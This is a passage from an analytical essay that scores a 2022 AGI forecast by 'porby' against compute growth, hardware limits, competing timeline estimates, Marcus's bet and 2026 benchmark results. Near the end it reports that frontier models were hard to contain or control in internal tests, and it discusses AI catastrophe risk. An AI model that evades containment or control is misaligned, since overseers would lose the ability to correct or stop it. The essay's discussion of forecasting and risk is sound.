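| July 2016 | $0.151 billion | 0.04 |
| July 2019 | $0.655 billion | 0.17 |
| July 2022 | $3.806 billion | 1 |
| April 2023 | $4.28 billion | 1.1 |
| October 2023 | $14.51 billion | 3.8 |
| July 2025 | $41.1 billion | 10.8 |
| October 2026 | about $108 billion | 28 |

Fivefold growth would have meant revenue of $19 billion by mid-2025, and Nvidia took in more than twice that. The last row comes from Xinhua's November 2026 report, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, which puts total revenue at $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers.

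Revenue is a poor measure of computing power, as porby acknowledged. It rises when Nvidia raises its prices, and it includes networking equipment. It also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and doesn't reflect how much faster each generation of chips is. Porby's scenario counted chip speed separately from production, so making five times as many chips, each four times as fast, would give 20 times the computing power. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has doubled every nine months since. That implies about 24-fold growth by mid-2025, close to porby's 20. Revenue had grown nearly elevenfold, so a dollar bought only about twice as much computing as in 2022, because the chips were faster, as porby expected,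 but each cost much more.

### How much the hyperscalers would own

Porby expected each hyperscaler (a company that runs very large data centers, such as Google or Microsoft) to have between 10,000 and 200,000 GPT3s, or 10 million to 200 million A100s, by September 2027. Nvidia's next chip, the H100, is about 3.2 times as fast as an A100 at the same precision, so this equals roughly 3 million to 63 million H100s.

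Nvidia's sales allow a rough check. Its latest quarterly sales, $108 billion, would buy 8.6 million A100s at the 2022 price. A dollar now buys about twice as much computing, so the quarter's sales are equivalent to about 17 million A100s, or 17,000 GPT3s. With quarterly sales doubling every nine months, total sales to date are nearly five times the latest quarter's, or about 83,000 GPT3s. If five hyperscalers own half of that, they have around 8,000 each, not counting any chips they designed themselves. At the same rate of growth, they would have nearly 20,000 each by September 2027.

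The forecast will therefore probably come true, but near the bottom of its range. Five companies with 200,000 GPT3s each would need a million in total, about twelve times as many as Nvidia has sold by this estimate. The forecast is also fairly easy to meet, because the top of its range is 20 times the bottom. Still, when porby wrote, Nvidia would have needed more than eight years to make 10,000 GPT3s for a single customer.

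### Physical limits and the forecasts for 2043

Porby also asked whether physics would stop chips from improving. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, proportional to temperature. Porby assumed a chip at 65°C that erases 128 bits per operation. On these assumptions, the operations an H100 performs in one second need at least 0.16 millijoules. The H100 uses 350 joules, about two million times as much. If efficiency doubled every 2.6 years, chips would take about 55 years to reach the limit. Porby did not expect them to get that close, but thought that coming within a factor of 1,000 was feasible for machine learning, which leaves room for efficiency to improve about 2,000 times.

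The commenter jacob_cannell, who knew the hardware literature well, called this analysis naive. Most of the energy in a modern chip goes into moving bits, and little into the logic operations that porby had counted. He thought the industry had good reasons to believe Moore's law was finally ending. Porby conceded that the analysis left a lot out, but doubted that a fuller one would change the conclusion.

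Their forecasts support this. Porby gave a 70% chance that chips would become at least 100 times as efficient at machine learning by 2043, and jacob_cannell still gave 65%. A hundredfold gain in 21 years requires a doubling every 3.2 years, somewhat slower than the historical rate. The criticism weakens the estimate of how far away the ultimate limit is, but porby's forecast requires chips to cover only a small part of that distance.

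Porby was more confident, at over 90%, that the hyperscalers would have at least a million GPT3s by 2043, equal to a billion A100s. If each hyperscaler has about 20,000 GPT3s in September 2027, one company could reach a million alone by doubling its stock every 2.8 years. Stocks now double about every nine months.

To show what compute on the scale of a million GPT3s could do, porby imagined Chinchilla with 1,000 times the parameters and 1,000 times the text, which that compute could train in about two months. The model would read 1.4 quadrillion tokens, nearly five times Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of all usable public text. Porby set aside the question of where the tokens would come from and wrote that one could not be highly confident such a model would stay weak and safe. One commenter answered that if all those tokens were about cooking, the result would be a very good predictor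 of recipes. That is a fair objection to a forecast based only on the amount of text, but it is weaker against models that also learn by reinforcement on problems whose answers are not in the text.

Porby's boldest claim about hardware was that the chips of 2022 were already sufficient for AGI, given the right software, and porby was again over 90% confident. Nobody has tested this, and a failed test would prove little because the software could be at fault. But the claim explains why porby's concession to jacob_cannell did so little to weaken the forecast. If the 2022 chips were sufficient, better chips would make AGI cheaper and easier to find, but the forecast would have held even if chips had stopped improving that year.

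## The argument from surprise, and the forecast of AGI around 2030

Around 2008, porby would have shrugged and given a median of 2080 or 2090 for AGI. Porby would also have guessed that computers would first beat professionals at Go sometime between 2030 and 2080. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, porby's median moved to about 2050. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, felt odd to porby but didn't change the estimate, which porby later called a mistake. After GPT-3, porby thought the estimate would have to shrink to about ten years if progress didn't slow and a successor brought further gains within a few years. GPT-4 had not appeared by September 2022, but Minerva, Gato and the image generators had, and porby's median became about 2030.

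Each time porby revised the forecast, the predicted date for AGI moved closer. Repeated revisions in the same direction are a bad sign, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now. Porby knew this after AlphaGo and still had to move the date again. In the last part of the argument in *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, porby turns that experience into a test for other people.

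### Undoing one's updates

The test is to take a current forecast, undo the changes that recent progress caused, and ask whether anyone would have held the earlier belief. If nobody would have, the current forecast is suspect. Porby applied the test to someone whose median in 2022 was 2080, close to what Beckstead's distribution implied.

Measured from 2022, that person expects to wait 58 years. Porby's own wait, measured from the same year, had shrunk from about 63 years to 8, roughly an eighth. Somebody equally surprised who now says 2080 should once have expected a wait eight times as long, which puts the old median near 2480. Hardly anyone in 2008 would have said that. (Porby's 2008 self thought AGI would definitely arrive by 2200.)

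However, the answer depends on how surprise changes a forecast. If the same evidence takes 55 years off every forecast instead of dividing the wait by eight, the old median was 2135, which plenty of people might have said in 2008. Using odds is cleaner. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance by 2040, and thinks the progress up to 2022 was ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't. Their odds are now 1 to 9, so before that progress they were 1 to 90, or about 1%, which some people did believe.

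So the rule checks whether a forecast is consistent, but it can't produce a date of 2030 by itself. It works best against people who never kept track of their beliefs, and porby suspected that most people with long timelines hadn't. In porby's account, they began asking about AGI after recent progress surprised them, and settled on a number that didn't sound too crazy.

Someone could also consistently hold a median of 2080 if they had expected the progress all along. Porby had never heard of such a person and wanted one to explain their model and join some prediction markets, where the MATH forecasts had just missed badly. Porby also asks people who expect a long wait whether they would have predicted in 2016 what transformers could do by 2022, and how inefficient an algorithm would have to be to fall short of AGI with a million GPT3s' worth of computing power.

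Porby also distrusted forecasts that start from near-ignorance. Someone who knows only that AGI doesn't exist yet might treat every date from now to the end of time as equally likely for its arrival. That makes the chance of AGI in the next thousand years practically zero, and it stays practically zero even after evidence that shortens the wait ten-trillion-fold. This starting point looks humble, but anyone who adopts it is extremely confident that AGI won't arrive soon.

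Porby compared many long timelines to working out a "semi-informative prior" after the major evidence has arrived and then forgetting to include that evidence. Beckstead had started from semi-informative priors, which are Tom Davidson's method. The comparison is a little unfair to Beckstead, because he had considered recent progress. He and porby really disagreed about whether that progress should have changed his view more.

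### Ten steps to less than 1%

The 2023 contest also drew an entry at the other extreme, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) split the arrival of AGI into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

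| Step by 2043 | Probability | Does AGI in porby's sense need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Yes |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | Perhaps |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | No |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | No |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | No |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Yes |
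| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | Yes |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | Assumed |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Assumed |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | Mostly assumed |

The product is 0.4%. Much of the gap between this and porby's forecast comes from how AGI is defined. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the contest to require systems already deployed at scale across nearly all valuable work, and they stressed that even a superhuman AGI would not qualify if it were expensive. Porby's definition doesn't require robots or a low price, and porby's predictions assume that the world stays roughly normal. Multiplying only the steps marked "yes" gives 38%, or 15% with the learning step included. Both figures are still well below porby's estimate, but no longer a hundred times smaller.

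They also disagree about computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated the human brain as the best guide to what AGI needs, and estimated its computing power at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. In porby's unit, that is roughly 640 to 6,400 GPT3s, so matching one brain would take $8 billion to $80 billion of 2022 chips. The pair allowed for an error of four orders of magnitude either way, but expected hardware to improve by at most two within 15 years. Porby regarded the brain as an upper bound, because humans were the first general intelligence on Earth and there is no reason to think they are the most efficient.

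Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The steps must average 79% each to give even a 10% chance overall, and 93% each to give a 50% chance. They defended the method by arguing that the steps are generic and the probabilities properly conditional. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does. That is the right kind of correction, but it may be too small. If the algorithms arrive early, there is more time for every later step, and AI can help with the robots and chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would speed up hardware much, since chips were already close to known limits of semiconductor physics.

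Porby's reasoning had the opposite weakness. Porby tried to imagine a story that reached 2043 with neither very strong AI nor some other catastrophe, but every attempt seemed to have a plot hole. This is poor evidence that there are no obstacles to strong AI, because there may be some that Porby failed to imagine.

### The people who were not surprised

Several commenters responded to porby's call for someone who hadn't been surprised by progress in AI. Florian Dietz wrote that the GPT models hadn't substantially surprised him, and that AlphaGo had surprised him mainly because of the resources DeepMind spent on it. His model of AI was clear enough to test, and AI overcame the hurdle he identified, deliberate reasoning, within two years.

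One commenter, SD Marlow, claimed to be among the unsurprised "from the fringe". Marlow rejected deep learning entirely as a route to AGI and said that AI had officially died in 2012. Someone who doesn't count any recent progress as AI research will never be surprised by it. Another commenter wasn't surprised because they were very uncertain, thinking that AGI might need anywhere from zero to about twenty more breakthroughs. That uncertainty is honest, but it gives little support for a median of 2080.

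Other commenters nominated Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning. One compared him to a literary critic who dislikes science fiction and can't predict the plot of the next novel, but knows in advance that he won't be impressed. Another, who worked in deep learning and agreed with Marcus, more usefully pointed to a bet with definite conditions.

In spring 2022 Elon Musk had said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him $100,000 against it. Others added to the stake, and within days Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, put the larger sum to him in public. Musk never took the bet. Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do these things:

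1. watch a movie and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert;
5. convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify.

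Marcus would lose if AI managed three of the five, and in June 2024 he clarified that a single system had to manage all three. Porby said that a system that did so would mean AGI was extremely close, if not already present.

Marcus ordered the tests from the easiest for most people to those needing the most expertise, and AI has come closest to passing the last one. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined, which Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) assessed in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. A formal proof at that level suggests that AI can now often translate an ordinary published proof into a form a computer can check, but the test requires it to do this for arbitrary proofs, which is harder.

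The coding test is harder to judge. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used over 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra on practical work and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. Two months later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra's successor first overall but called it bad at software engineering. The test requires 10,000 lines of code without a bug, which human teams also rarely achieve.

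Leading models can now take in hours of video or a whole novel at once, so length is no longer the obstacle to the movie and novel tests. Marcus didn't specify how well a system must understand motives to pass, and there is little evidence of how models do on arbitrary films. Cooking is the clearest failure. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and cooking in a stranger's real kitchen is much harder. A single system might still pass three tests without cooking anything. A lenient referee could perhaps decide the bet against Marcus already, though a strict one would wait.

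### Scoring a forecast before its date

Porby's forecast stayed the same through 2023. In April, a month after GPT-4's release, porby wrote that the model was "pretty much what I expected". Neither the May revision for the contest nor the December review, the last update found, changed the date. By porby's own rule, this counts in the forecast's favor, because someone who was not surprised by GPT-4 had no reason to revise.

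In March 2023 the commenter moridinamael asked whether to declare porby right or wait until AI had more clearly crossed the threshold. Sen, the commenter who had archived the post, replied that porby had given AGI by 2025 a probability of about 5% or less, and an 80% chance of catastrophe if it did come that early. Declaring AGI in 2023 would therefore make porby wrong on both counts. Porby agreed that existing models did not meet the post's definition.

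Sen argued that people who make such predictions should not only have them recorded but also answer for them in proportion to the harm their errors do to society. Porby was willing to lose reputation over a mistake, but asked whether society would also reward a correct forecast, and warned that Sen's principle ended in "arresting seismologists". Sen offered respect as the reward. Daniel Kokotajlo had defended people with failed predictions against people who had made none, and he has since acted on that view by publishing regular forecasts at the AI Futures Project.

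By December 2026 the economy had not been transformed in the Future Fund's sense. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In February, one of its researchers tried to automate his job, and AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the leading models averaged 65% on the grading criteria. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, but that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the key findings.

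Price is a smaller obstacle than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected, at least for work on a screen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, puts the price of Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens, so $25 buys about 625,000 tokens, enough for several novels. Users also pay for everything an agent reads, and Kan and colleagues note that many tasks still aren't worth the model's price. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

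AGI in porby's sense may be much nearer. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI is here, and Mowshowitz quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Neither was using porby's definition. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) comes closer to it, reporting that both companies hold models far stronger than their public ones and that these models were hard to contain or control in internal tests. This is the kind of evidence one would expect shortly before or after a system meets porby's test, though it doesn't establish a threat to human survival.

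### Other people's dates

In 2022, a median forecast of 2030 for AGI was unusually early. That summer, AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who had worked on the question for years, had just moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040.

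Experts' forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. A comment in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that AI experts gave a 25% chance that AI would do all tasks better than a human by 2032, yet expected the automation of all jobs to take far longer.

Four years later, porby's date is no longer early. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little in August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had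 given only even odds of that before 2029.

The forecast jumped because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. Because the estimate is so uncertain, the forecast could move back. But if the estimate is roughly right, AI is already speeding up its own development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought such a speedup would help little with hardware.

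The surprise at AI progress that porby described in 2022 has become common. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. Under porby's rule, forecasters who missed by that much should now expect AGI clearly earlier than they did before.

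Under the rule, people with short timelines also have something to explain. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a skeptic debates an opponent who gives about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. The skeptic complains that people who are confident of AGI soon mostly don't explain their reasoning when he asks. This is close to porby's complaint about people with longer timelines.

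If AGI in porby's sense arrives in 2027 or 2028, it will be earlier than porby's median but well within the forecast, which put half the probability before 2030. The forecast also gave little probability to AGI arriving in the years up to 2025, and it did not arrive in those years.

### The probability of disaster

Porby's P(doom), the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster, depended on the year in which AGI arrives. The post's curve starts at about 80% for AGI by 2025 and falls for later dates. With exactly 50 years to prepare, porby might have put it slightly below the Future Fund's 15%, and with 100 years "we're probably fine". The curve falls because safety researchers would use the extra time, and porby expected it to hardly fall at all without a serious effort.

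To get the overall risk, porby weighted this curve by the probability of AGI arriving in each year. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and the risk is 60% if it arrives by then and 15% if it arrives later, the overall risk is 37.5%. That is more than double the fund's figure of 15%, even though the calculation uses the same 15% for AGI after 2030. Under this method, expecting AGI sooner leads to a higher estimate of risk. Roko, who expected AGI around 2040, thought 40% was reasonable.

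To make the danger concrete, porby suggested that readers privately imagine trying to do enormous damage, and then imagine thinking a hundred times faster. Porby claimed to have a better than 2% chance of killing millions of people using only the resources already available to them. One commenter stopped being persuaded at that point, because capable and well-funded groups have had such intentions and, heads of state aside, none has succeeded. That record is evidence against the 2% figure, but weaker evidence against the danger from AGI, because porby worried about attackers, human or artificial, with abilities that those groups never had.

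Porby also didn't think that an AI needed goals of its own to be dangerous. A very capable token predictor could become an agent once somebody wrapped it in a program that kept running it and carried out its suggestions. Companies now sell coding agents that work much like this.

Porby's P(doom) had fallen a little by April 2023, for what porby called technical reasons, and was about 30% by December. Porby also reported correcting a modeling error in the earlier estimate. Porby's timelines had not changed, so none of the drop came from expecting AGI later.
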